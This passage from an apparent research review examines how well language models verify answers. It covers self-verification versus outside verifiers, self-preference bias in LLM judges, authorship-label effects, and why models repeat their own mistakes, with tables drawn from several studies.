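Verifier gains were largest on AIME, GSM8K, 3SAT and Sudoku, whether the verifier was the generator itself, a related model or an unrelated one. Verifiers were also more accurate on these tasks relative to how well models solved the problems. Gains were smaller on GPQA, CommonsenseQA, the two MMLU sets and matrix multiplication. Self-verification added little even on the four tasks with the largest gains.

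Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to how much easier it is to check an answer than to find one. In 3SAT, the solver must choose true or false for each of several variables so that every clause in a list holds, and checking a proposed choice takes one pass through the list. Factual questions have no similarly easy check. Song and colleagues had likewise found gains on Sudoku but almost none on factual recall.

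The puzzles were small, however, so the result is weak evidence about problems that are hard to solve. Each Sudoku grid had only 12 empty cells. The 3SAT problems had at most eight variables and eight clauses. Random values satisfy a clause with three different variables seven times in eight, so they would satisfy eight such clauses about a third of the time.

Across the nine benchmarks, same-family and cross-family verification produced larger gains on tasks that the models solved more often. Self-verification showed essentially no such relationship. AIME did not fit the general trend, and Lu and colleagues suggest that some models had been trained on similar problems during post-training. The AIME set includes contests from 1983 to 2025, so many of its problems had been public for years.

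### The same answers with a different verifier

Agrawal and colleagues ran a cleaner test by keeping the answers fixed and changing only the verifier. Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Gemma 3 4B generated answers to GSM8K problems. Mistral and Gemma also answered problems from MATH-500 and the mathematics questions in JEEBench, which come from an Indian engineering entrance exam. About half the problems were originals, and the rest had one condition changed. Each generator wrote four solutions per problem. If their final answers differed, a verifier compared them in a single call, listing the facts and conditions each solution relied on before judging it. The system then returned an accepted answer, or the majority answer if the verifier had accepted none.

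The verifier was either the generator itself or gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI reasoning model with 117 billion parameters. The table shows the verifier's verdicts on the problems where the solutions disagreed, and the change in accuracy over all problems compared with a majority vote.

| Benchmark and verifier | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Change from majority vote (points) |
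|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, same model | 57.0% | 36.5% | −3.3 |
| GSM8K, gpt-oss-120b | 86.7% | 1.8% | +5.0 |
| MATH-500, same model | 56.3% | 43.3% | −2.3 |
| MATH-500, gpt-oss-120b | 60.8% | 5.2% | +5.9 |
| JEEBench, same model | 44.6% | 42.5% | −2.2 |
| JEEBench, gpt-oss-120b | 25.0% | 0.5% | +3.5 |

The loss on JEEBench could be due to chance, but the other five changes are statistically significant. Because gpt-oss-120b had also helped approve the altered problems, Agrawal and colleagues reported results on the originals separately. On the originals, it still gained 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points.

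A verifier has to be much better than chance to improve on a vote. On the GSM8K problems that Agrawal and colleagues used for development, an answer with three of the four votes was correct 77.8% of the time (odds of about 3.5 to 1), and one with a single vote 9.7% of the time (about 0.11 to 1). A verdict must multiply the odds that the single-vote answer is correct by more than 32 to make it the better choice. When the generators checked their own answers, they accepted correct ones only 1.6 times as often as wrong ones.

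Self-verification was at least as accurate as a single answer in these systems, but less accurate than the vote. On GSM8K, it matched the 85.1% accuracy of one sample, and on the other two benchmarks it was one to three points higher. This is consistent with the small positive gains that Lu and colleagues found. The form of the check also mattered. When the generators picked the most consistent of their four solutions, accuracy did not differ significantly from the vote on any benchmark. When gpt-oss-120b compared the candidates in free-form reasoning instead of a fixed list, it gained 5.6, 9.6 and 12.7 points.

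The experiment shows that changing the verifier can turn a loss into a gain, but it does not show which property of the verifier is responsible. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that gpt-oss-120b differs from the generators in family, size and reasoning training.

Jain (2026), in *The Self-Verification Cliff*, tested newer models on 86 AIME problems, with eight samples for each. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct answer on 54.7% of the problems (47) but selected a correct one on only 41.9% (36). Jain calculates that self-selection recovered 36% of the possible improvement from sampling. If that improvement is measured from the accuracy of a single sample, the single-sample accuracy was about 35%, and self-selection added about seven percentage points. Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 43% of its possible improvement. The stronger generator had the larger gap between producing and selecting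 a correct answer, but two models are too few to establish that the gap widens as models improve.

Jain also replaced the model's own judgement with outside verifiers. A stronger verifier from another family scored 3.5 points higher than self-selection, and a weaker one scored 2.3 points lower. On 86 problems, these are differences of three and two problems. Even if the stronger verifier had corrected three selections and introduced no new errors, a standard two-sided test would give a p-value of 0.25, well above the usual 0.05 threshold. The direction of each difference is plausible, but the study is too small to confirm it.

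A stronger verifier can also be unreliable. In *SIEVE*, Doguk Kim (2026) tested six Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models with 2 to 31 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a simple self-check did not improve any of them, and it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score by 15.5 points. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, used as a stronger outside verifier, rejected up to 14.4% of a model's correct answers and accepted up to 89.5% of a model's wrong answers. The highest acceptance rate was for a Gemma model, and similarity may have contributed, since Gemini and Gemma both come from Google. Faulty answer keys may also be a cause, because good models get few GSM8K problems wrong, so correct answers mismarked as wrong could make up a large share of the total.

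### When a different verifier is worth having

There is better evidence for using a stronger verifier than for using one that merely differs from the generator. Agrawal and colleagues found large gains with a much stronger model, and Zhou and colleagues found that models which solved more problems were generally better verifiers. None of these studies isolates the effect of using a different model, which would require comparing equally strong verifiers from the generator's own family and from another family on the same answers.

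A strong verifier helps most when the generator is of weak to medium ability and the problems are neither very easy nor very hard. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to check answers to 181 fairly easy mathematics problems. The check cut Gemma 2 27B's lead in accuracy over Gemma 2 9B from 10.3 points to 2.5. With strong generators, or on very easy or very hard problems, GPT-4o was hardly more useful than Qwen2.5-7B, and neither raised accuracy by more than about ten points. Hard problems are difficult to check partly because a verifier often compares the answer with its own, which may be wrong. In 39.1% of the cases where GPT-4o rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, it had made a mistake in its own solution.

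Anyone with access to a stronger model could also ask it to solve the problem. A verifier can only choose among the answers it receives, and on JEEBench the small generators produced a correct answer to only 41.8% of the problems. Agrawal and colleagues did not measure how well gpt-oss-120b would have done alone. The strongest reason to use it only as a verifier is therefore to save computation. Zhou and colleagues describe a case in which a weak generator with a strong verifier matched the strong model working alone and used fewer tokens. The saving depends on how often the verifier runs. When Agrawal and colleagues ran free-form checks only where the four solutions disagreed, they used 21% more tokens than the vote on GSM8K and 69% more on JEEBench.

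Using another developer's model to check answers gives only limited independence. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Two models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy had a larger effect, with an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raising agreement by about 5 points. Hossain and colleagues also found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate frontier judges than in their main group of ten, even when the judges came from different providers. As models improve, choosing a verifier from a different developer therefore becomes a less reliable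 way to avoid shared mistakes.

A second verifier can still prevent serious errors. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents searched for a proof of an open problem. In three of 12 reviews, a Gemini verifier approved a solution that a GPT verifier rejected, so a system that relied on Gemini alone would have announced a false breakthrough three times. The paper credits the disagreement between the verifiers. However, only Gemini approved any solutions in these reviews, so the GPT verifier alone would have blocked the same three. The example therefore supports using a stricter verifier at least as much as using a different one.

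If two candidate verifiers are equally strong, the similarity results favour the one from a different family to the generator, though probably by a modest amount. A weaker verifier from another family is a poor choice unless tests on the generator's own answers show otherwise. Iyengar argues for deciding such questions with a small labelled trial, which his planning method uses to choose the generators, the number of samples and the amount of checking. Across seven benchmarks, the method came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule he tested lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

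The trial must contain enough wrong answers, because the false acceptance rate is measured only on those. With 100 independent wrong answers, an estimated rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 10 points. A generator that is right 90% of the time would have to produce about 1,000 answers to yield 100 wrong ones. One answer key can grade many samples of the same problem, which saves labelling, but repeated mistakes on one problem provide less information than mistakes on different problems.

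## Whether models favour answers because they wrote them

A model may accept its own wrong answer because it favours answers it wrote, or because it cannot tell that the answer is wrong, in which case it would accept the same mistake from any author. Hiding who wrote the answer can help only with favouritism. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which a judge model compares its own answer with another model's. In self-verification, all the candidates come from the same model, and if it overrates them all by the same amount, their ranking does not change. The comparisons between models are still the best evidence on whether models favour their own answers and how strongly.

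### Deserved and undeserved votes

A judge is often right to prefer its own answer. If a strong model beats a weak one on 80% of problems and votes for itself 80% of the time, it has shown no bias. Its overall voting rate can also hide a bias, as a formula from Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, makes clear. Let A be the share of comparisons in which the judge's answer is the better one. The judge votes for itself in a share d of those comparisons (deserved votes) and in a share u of the others (undeserved votes). Its total share of votes for itself is Ad + (1 − A)u, and subtracting A gives the overall bias:

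(1 − A)u − A(1 − d).

With A = 0.8, d = 0.85 and u = 0.6, both terms equal 0.12 and the bias is zero. Yet this judge prefers its own answer in 60% of the cases where that answer is worse. Studies of self-preference therefore need to measure u separately, and this requires knowing which answer is better.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks that a program can grade: MATH-500, 1,000 questions from MMLU, and the programming tasks in MBPP+. Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, each compared their own answers with those of seven other models, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. The prompt called the two models "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie. To tell deserved votes from undeserved ones, Chen and colleagues used only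 the problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct.

Models that solved more problems were also better judges, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 on the three benchmarks. They voted for their own answers more often too, and those answers were usually correct. When Qwen2.5-72B voted for itself on MATH-500, its answer was the correct one about 97% of the time, compared with 52% for Llama 3.2 3B.

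However, on MATH-500 problems that the judge itself got wrong, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a correct one 86% of the time, and Llama 3.2 3B did so 33% of the time. Models that were better at solving the problems did this more often on MATH-500 and MMLU, though the trend was less clear on MBPP+.

A judge can prefer its own answer in most of the cases where that answer is wrong, even though nearly all its votes for itself are deserved. Suppose a strong model is right on 95 of 100 problems and its opponent is right on the other five. If the model votes for itself on 92 of the 95 and on four of the five, 92 of its 96 votes for itself are deserved, but it has still preferred its own answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

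Such a rate can also depend on very few cases. The 86% for Qwen2.5-72B is an unweighted average over seven opponents. The rate was exactly 100% against five of them, 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small. Weak models rarely solve a problem that Qwen2.5-72B misses, so each 100% probably comes from a handful of problems, but it counts as much in the average as the result against GPT-4o.

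### Another model's wrong answer as a control

Undeserved votes may come from poor judgement rather than self-preference. A model that got a problem wrong doesn't understand it well, so it may judge every answer to it badly. It might vote almost at random, or vote just as readily for another model's answer that contains the same mistake. Roytburg and colleagues designed a control for this.

They start with a problem that the judge got wrong and an opponent got right. The judge compares its own wrong answer with the opponent's correct one, and they record the probability that it votes for its own, averaged over both orders. Next, they find other models that also got the problem wrong and put one of their answers in the place of the judge's. The judge then compares this answer with the same correct one. Its own text is no longer in the comparison, so self-preference cannot explain any votes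 that the wrong answer still receives. If several models got the problem wrong, they average the results. The measure of self-preference is the difference:

excess = P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong answer).

They average this over problems and test whether the average is above zero. For open-ended tasks such as translation, which have no answer key, other language models judge which response is worse.

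Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to the set-ups of four earlier studies, including that of Chen and colleagues, across 37,448 comparisons. Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The table shows the results on MATH-500.

| Judge | Items | Votes for own wrong answer | Excess over the control (points) |
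|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71 | 48.1% | −1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 49.7% | +9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28 | 35.7% | −2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 24 | 49.1% | +12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 144 | 30.6% | −5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 129 | 32.9% | −4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73 | 28.3% | −2.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 21.4% | −3.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 106 | 40.8% | −1.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99 | 42.7% | +1.4 |

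Seven of the eleven judges voted for their own wrong answers slightly less often than for other models' wrong answers, although the paper's text gives the number as five. Only the two largest Qwen models favoured their own wrong answers by a statistically significant margin. Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 54.1% of the time, which implies a rate of about 34% for other models' wrong answers.

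Twenty items is a very small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain this result. The excess was positive against all six opponents with data, and the same model also had an excess of 19.3 points on MMLU and 10.3 on MBPP+.

A bigger concern is whether the control answers were equally convincing. Qwen2.5-72B is one of the strongest models in the set, so its wrong answers may have won more votes than other models' only because they were harder to spot. Roytburg and colleagues found that the control models' overall success rates were close to the judges' own. They also repeated the analysis with only the two models closest to each judge in accuracy. This lowered the average excess over the three benchmarks with answer keys from 12.8 to 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B and from 11.6 to 3.9 for Qwen2.5-32B, with standard errors of almost 4 points. Some self-preference in the largest Qwen models remains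 plausible, but it is probably smaller than the figures in the table.

The results also varied by task. Llama 3.3 70B had no excess on MATH-500 but an excess of 23.3 points on MMLU. GPT-4 voted for its own inferior news summaries about 20 points less often than for other models' inferior summaries, but these controls came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and may have been better. The 10.4% is an average over very different cases, so it is not a reliable estimate for any particular model.

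### Familiar text or recognised text

If a judge does favour its own text, it must respond to something in that text, because the prompt doesn't name the author. One proposed cause is familiarity. A model may prefer text that it finds predictable, and it usually finds its own text more predictable than other models'. The standard measure is *perplexity*:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token).

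A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. Lower perplexity means more familiar text. The other proposed cause is recognition, in which the judge identifies a text as its own and favours it. If familiarity is the cause, the judge should favour any predictable text, including text by related models, whereas recognition should lead it to favour only text it takes to be its own.

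In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested both explanations using a format close to self-verification. The judge receives one response and one criterion, and outputs whether the response meets it. In LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the criteria were 5,685 tests, and the judge had to predict whether a program would pass each one. In IFEval, they were simple instructions such as "no commas". Pombal and colleagues divided each judge's false acceptance rate on its own responses by its average rate on responses from other model families, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

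| Judge on LiveCodeBench | Own failed tests accepted | Other families' failed tests accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

The ratio for GPT-5 seems hard to reconcile with the small effects Roytburg and colleagues found. GPT-5 failed fewer tests than any other model, and its failures were probably subtler, so Pombal and colleagues looked at tests that both GPT-5 and one other strong model had failed. GPT-5 still accepted its own failures 5.5 times as often as those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1 times as often as those of gpt-oss-120b, and 12.3 times as often as those of Qwen3 235B. Each comparison used 209 to 247 tests, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but all three are clearly above 1.

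Two programs that fail the same test can differ in how hard they are to judge, since one may miss a rare case and the other may not run. GPT-5 may also have repeated a misunderstanding of the problem when it judged the test. That would be own-error acceptance, which doesn't require a preference for its own writing. The ratios show that GPT-5 was a poor judge of its own failing programs, but they don't identify the cause.

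On IFEval, where the criteria leave little room for misunderstanding, most ratios were between 1.0 and 1.3, and only two of the twelve judges had ratios significantly different from 1. Subjective criteria can leave more room for bias. On HealthBench, which grades medical conversations partly on matters such as tone, GPT-5 scored itself about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than a majority vote of five other judges did, after correcting for its general strictness.

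Pombal and colleagues tested whether familiarity explains the bias by computing perplexity for the nine open-weight judges and comparing responses in the quarter most predictable to each judge. If familiarity were the whole cause, the ratio in that quarter should be close to 1. It was 0.94 on IFEval but 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, so perplexity did not fully explain the bias on code. The less predictable quarters contained too few of the judges' own responses for a useful comparison.

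They also asked these judges whether they had written each response. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own programs that they recognised and 0.72 for those they did not. On IFEval, the two ratios were 1.16 and 1.09, too close to distinguish. The result on code fits the recognition explanation, but a model may instead claim a program as its own because it would have solved the problem in the same way, which would also make it likely to miss the mistake.

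*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for familiarity from judges that never scored their own responses. Models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared responses to 194 open-ended prompts, making 9,312 judgements in total. Every family judged every pair of families.

Awuni and colleagues found the same confusion between quality and bias that Chen and colleagues had addressed. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's responses 16 points more support than it gave other families' responses, while the Yi judge gave Yi's slightly less. But the other judges also gave Qwen's responses more support and Yi's less. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared different judges on the same responses. Qwen's responses received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, while Yi's received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others.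 The advantage was 7.6 points in both cases and averaged 6.7 points across all four families. Controlling for quality with human preferences hardly changed the estimated effect.

Text from a judge's own family was much more predictable to the judge, with a perplexity of about 2 compared with 4 for text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their statistical model, the effect of sharing a family shrank by 61%. They warn that this does not prove that familiarity caused 61% of the preference. Some other property, such as a style the family learned in training, could make a text both more predictable to the judge and more likely to be preferred. A direct test would vary the predictability of a response while keeping its quality constant.

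These results suggest that familiarity partly explains why judges prefer related models' prose. It explains their judgments of code less well, since the judges studied treated their own programs differently from other programs of similar perplexity. None of these experiments tested familiarity on mathematical solutions.

### What a false label does

A more direct way to study the effect of authorship is to mislabel who wrote an answer. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, did this with ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. To remove differences in writing style, they had each model choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences instead of writing its own. Each model did this 30 times. The choices were still recognisable, since a simple classifier identified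 the model behind a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

All ten models first scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7, with the source of each selection hidden. Seven gave their own selections higher scores on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, of 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they excluded two judges that gave almost every selection one of two adjacent scores. A second analysis that kept all ten judges also found no significant average effect, though individual judges varied widely in both directions.

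The second experiment used pairs of selections, one by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had scored about equally. The judge then saw each selection twice, labelled once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". The "your own" label raised the score by 0.43 points, whichever model had made the selection. The true author made almost no difference, but because the pairs were matched on score, this result can't show whether the judge favours its own selections without labels.

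The labels affected judges differently. Six judges raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as someone else's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for work labelled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for work labelled as someone else's. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores with either label. Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals and found a smaller effect on overall quality scores, 0.20 points on a 10-point scale. The effect reversed for feasibility, with scores 0.12 points lower under the "your own" label.

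The experiment shows that a model can favour work merely because the prompt labels it as the model's own. But both tasks were subjective, and the label may matter less when the judge can check a calculation.

### Hiding or rewording the author

Leaving out the author's name prevents the label effect and has no downside. A self-verification system that puts each candidate in a fresh prompt already does this. The risk is greater in systems that ask a model to review "your previous answer", or that keep the answer in the same conversation, where its position shows who wrote it. If every candidate carries the same label, the label raises all their scores by about the same amount, so it matters mainly when the system accepts answers that score above a fixed threshold.

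Hiding the writer's name does not remove all self-preference, though. The judges in the experiment by Chen and colleagues were not told who had written the answers, and neither were the judges that compared code or instructions in the study by Pombal and colleagues. Any self-preference these judges showed therefore came from the text itself.

A stronger measure is to reword the answers so that the judge cannot recognise its own style. Roytburg and colleagues reran the set-up of a 2025 study by Mahbub and Feng, which reworded answers to reading-comprehension questions by substituting synonyms and paraphrasing. Before the control, the three judges voted for their own wrong answers 30% to 35% of the time. After it, the excess was −6.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B, −7.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and +6.5 points for Llama 4 Scout. Two of the three judges therefore had no measurable self-preference for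 rewording to remove.

Rewording also does not prevent bias from an explicit label. In the experiment with research proposals, Chae and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrite every proposal in a common style, but the labels still changed the scores.

In mathematics, a paraphrase of a wrong argument still contains the wrong step, so a judge that misunderstands the problem will probably accept it again. Paraphrasing might also introduce errors into a correct proof. There is little reason to take that risk in self-verification, where the candidates do not compete with other authors' work.

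### Reasoning before the verdict

Developers can also let the judge reason in writing before it gives a verdict. Chen and colleagues found that this reduced undeserved votes for all five models they tested, on all three benchmarks. Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the same five models and got less consistent results (see the table for MATH-500).

| Judge | Undeserved votes, Chen and colleagues: without → with reasoning | Excess over the control, Roytburg and colleagues: without → with reasoning (points) |
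|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% → 22.8% | −4.7 → −7.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.3% → 21.2% | −3.8 → +4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% → 19.3% | +9.4 → +18.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.5% → 27.0% | −2.8 → +18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.0% → 56.2% | +12.4 → +8.3 |

With reasoning, the excess rose for three of the five models. In the runs by Roytburg and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B voted for its own wrong answers 49.7% of the time without reasoning and 46.6% with it, while its votes for other models' wrong answers fell from about 40% to 28%. Reasoning apparently helped it find other models' mistakes more than its own.

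On MMLU, the excess fell for all five models, although the paper's text describes a rise. On MBPP+, it fell for four of the five. Some of these changes may reflect a different mix of problems, because the number of items differed greatly between the two conditions. For example, Qwen2.5-7B had 29 items on MATH-500 without reasoning and 148 with it.

Chen and colleagues also tested models that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. These models had the lowest rates of undeserved votes in almost every comparison. On MBPP+, the rate was 5.4% for the 32-billion-parameter version, compared with 30.1% for Qwen2.5-32B with ordinary reasoning. But the DeepSeek versions are different models, and they judged different answers (their own), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning.

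Pombal and colleagues found no reduction in self-preference on IFEval when the same model reasoned more. The ratio for GPT-5 was 1.71 with low effort and 1.60 with high effort, a difference well within the margin of error. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio was 0.98 at the default setting and 1.63 with high effort, while its share of correct verdicts rose from 84% to 92%.

The ratio of a judge's false acceptance rate for its own answers to its rate for other models' answers can rise even when both rates fall. Suppose that reasoning cuts the rate from 36% to 16% for the judge's own answers and from 36% to 10% for other models' answers. The ratio rises from 1.0 to 1.6, although the judge now accepts fewer than half as many of its own wrong answers. The judge has become less fair in a contest between models but more useful for self-verification, where only the rate for its own answers affects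 which wrong answers survive.

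## Why a model repeats its own mistake when it checks

A wrong answer usually has a cause, such as a missing fact or a misread condition. That cause is still there when the same model checks the answer in a fresh prompt. If it leads the model to accept the mistake, the generator and the verifier have made a *shared error*, which hiding the author's name cannot prevent.

### Solving again works like a vote

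The simplest way to check an answer is to solve the problem again and compare. This check accepts an answer as often as the model produces that answer to the problem. In the AIME example at the start, a fresh attempt by Gemini 1.5 Pro would confirm the wrong answer, 1, about 62% of the time and the correct answer, 601, about 0.5% of the time. Like a majority vote, this check favours the most frequent answer, whether or not it is correct. The verifier in that example found 601 because it examined the written argument rather than solving the problem again.

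In the extreme case, a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models trivia and science questions. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all agreed with the first answer. Larger models made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, but far fewer other errors. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters also estimated how likely their own answers were to be true. A correct answer received a higher estimate than a wrong one in 67–85% of comparisons when the wrong answers varied between samples, but in only 53–75% when they were self-consistent. Guessing would give 50%.

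### Six models judge one another's wrong answers

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models accept their own errors more readily than those of other models. Their experiments used medical images, not mathematics. Six small open models that take images and text, including Qwen3-VL-8B and MedGemma-1.5-4B, answered questions about X-rays, scans and tissue samples from five datasets. Each model then judged its own answers in a fresh prompt.

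The models accepted 71% of their wrong answers on average, and the published figures imply that they accepted about 81% of their correct ones. Because these rates are so close, checking helps little. With an initial accuracy of 41%, roughly that of these models, only about 45% of the accepted answers would be correct.

To check whether these rates simply meant that the models accept almost anything, Jin and colleagues had every model judge all 20,394 wrong answers from the six models, without being told which model wrote each one. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much more readily each verifier accepted its own wrong answers, after allowing for its general leniency and for how convincing each generator's mistakes were.

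The result is an odds ratio. The odds of acceptance are the chance of accepting divided by the chance of rejecting, so a verifier that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers has odds of 1.5. The lowest of the six odds ratios, 2.32, would raise these odds to about 3.5, an acceptance rate of 78%. The highest, 8.53, would raise them to about 12.8, or 93%. All six were clearly above 1.

The models' tendency to accept their own errors might be part of a general preference for their own answers. To test this, Jin and colleagues had the models judge another 1,200 answers, half of them correct. The last two columns of the table show how much more often each verifier accepted its own answers than other models' answers in this second experiment.

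| Verifier | Odds ratio for own wrong answers | Extra acceptance of own wrong answers (points) | Extra acceptance of own correct answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 18.7 | 4.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 18.1 | 8.1 |

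The average excess was 17.6 points for wrong answers and 10.5 for correct ones. The 7.1-point difference is statistically significant, so a model's equal preference for all its own answers cannot fully explain the result.

This difference is less certain than the odds ratios because it comes from only three of the models, and because verifiers already accept most correct answers, which leaves less room for an excess on those answers. HuatuoGPT-Vision's excess was 10 points larger for wrong answers than for correct ones, but it was about the same for both on the odds scale, which has no such ceiling. None of the six differences was significant on that scale.

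A model may also accept its own correct answers more often than another model's for reasons other than self-preference. If it answered a question correctly, it will probably accept that answer again, but it may reject another model's correct answer to a question it would get wrong. Jin and colleagues do not claim to know the mechanism, but mention shared blind spots and answer style as possible causes.

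### A fresh attempt repeats the error

Even when a wrong answer is hidden so that it can't mislead the verifier, models often seem to make the same mistake again. Jin and colleagues had the models answer again without seeing their first answer. When the first answer was wrong, the second repeated it or was compatible with the same error in 79.0% of cases. In a separate analysis of 1,503 wrong answers, only 8.3% of the new attempts were correct.

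Asking for a verdict gave a false acceptance rate of 68–76%, depending on the dataset. Accepting an answer whenever a fresh attempt agreed with it raised the rate to 83–95%. When Jin and colleagues marked the relevant part of the image or cropped the image to it, the verifiers did not clearly get better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, although this test covered only 194 cases.

### A narrower question

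Jin and colleagues propose a repair called *MirageCheck*, which asks the model about one visible detail instead of the whole answer. It applies only to answers that the model has already accepted. Suppose the model has diagnosed pneumonia from a chest X-ray. It first answers the question again without seeing this diagnosis, and suggests fluid around the lung. Three steps follow, all using the same model in fresh prompts:

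1. *Contrast*: without the image, the model turns the disagreement into a neutral question, such as whether the angle between the diaphragm and the chest wall is sharp or blunted.
2. *Measure*: the model sees the image and this question, but neither diagnosis, and records what it observes.
3. *Bind*: without the image, the model receives the observation and both diagnoses in random order, and picks the one that the observation supports.

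If the model picks the original diagnosis, the acceptance stands. Otherwise the system withdraws it.

MirageCheck reduced the average false acceptance rate from 71% to 45%, though another table in the paper gives a larger drop, from 73% to 40%. The models also accepted fewer correct answers, about 64% instead of 81%. At an initial accuracy of 41%, about 50% of accepted answers would be correct, compared with 45% for the plain check. This is a moderate gain for about nine model calls per answer. On the expert-level questions in MedXpert-QA, the method was still barely better than chance at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

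Tests on part of one dataset suggest that the narrower question matters more than hiding which answer came first. Without the contrast step, the false acceptance rate rose from 53% to 72%. Showing the two answers during the measure step raised it by only 3 points. Revealing the original answer during the bind step raised it by 1 point, which is within the margin of error. If favouritism were the main problem, revealing the original answer would probably have raised the rate more.

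More calls alone did not have the same effect. On two datasets, a majority vote over nine plain checks accepted 76% of wrong answers, compared with 56% for MirageCheck. But the nine checks ran at temperature 0, where repeated calls are nearly identical, so this was a weak test of whether extra calls help.

False acceptances can do more damage when a system reuses the verdicts. Jin and colleagues ran five rounds in which each model judged its answer, received the verdict with an explanation, and answered again. With the plain check, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, and 87.7% of the initially wrong answers led to at least one false acceptance. With MirageCheck, that share fell to 42.7% and accuracy ended at 41.3%. Better verdicts stopped the decline but did not lead to more correct answers overall. MedGemma, however, made more false acceptances with MirageCheck on three of the five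 datasets. The feedback prompt may have caused part of the decline, because it apparently asked for "a corrected answer" even when the model had judged its answer correct.

### Mistakes a model could correct

Models sometimes fail to correct mistakes even when they have the knowledge to do so. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same wrong solution either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. On altered GSM8K solutions, 14 open models without reasoning training succeeded 88% of the time when the error was in the user's message, but only 18% when it was in their own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed most of the gap. Reasoning models had little or no gap even without this addition.

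Self-verification in a fresh prompt avoids this problem because the answer no longer appears as the model's own words. But planted errors are easier to correct than real ones. When Tsui gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters their own earlier errors in a user message, they reached the right answer only 4–11% of the time. The models may have noticed some of the other errors without being able to fix them. Still, for these small models, a fresh prompt seems to remove only a minor cause of repeated mistakes.

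### Checking only the most visible condition

A verifier can also miss a mistake because it never checks the condition that the answer violates. In the AIME problem, the triple (100, 100, 100) satisfies both equations, so a verifier that confirms this but doesn't check for other triples will accept the answer 1.

In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of partial checking using claims about clinical trials, scientific tables and charts. They altered true claims so that the evidence still supported the most prominent statement but contradicted a less prominent one. All eight commercial models they tested rejected these claims less often than ordinary false claims. On charts, the rejection rate fell from 87.3% to 60.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 92.5% to 87.7% for GPT-5.4.

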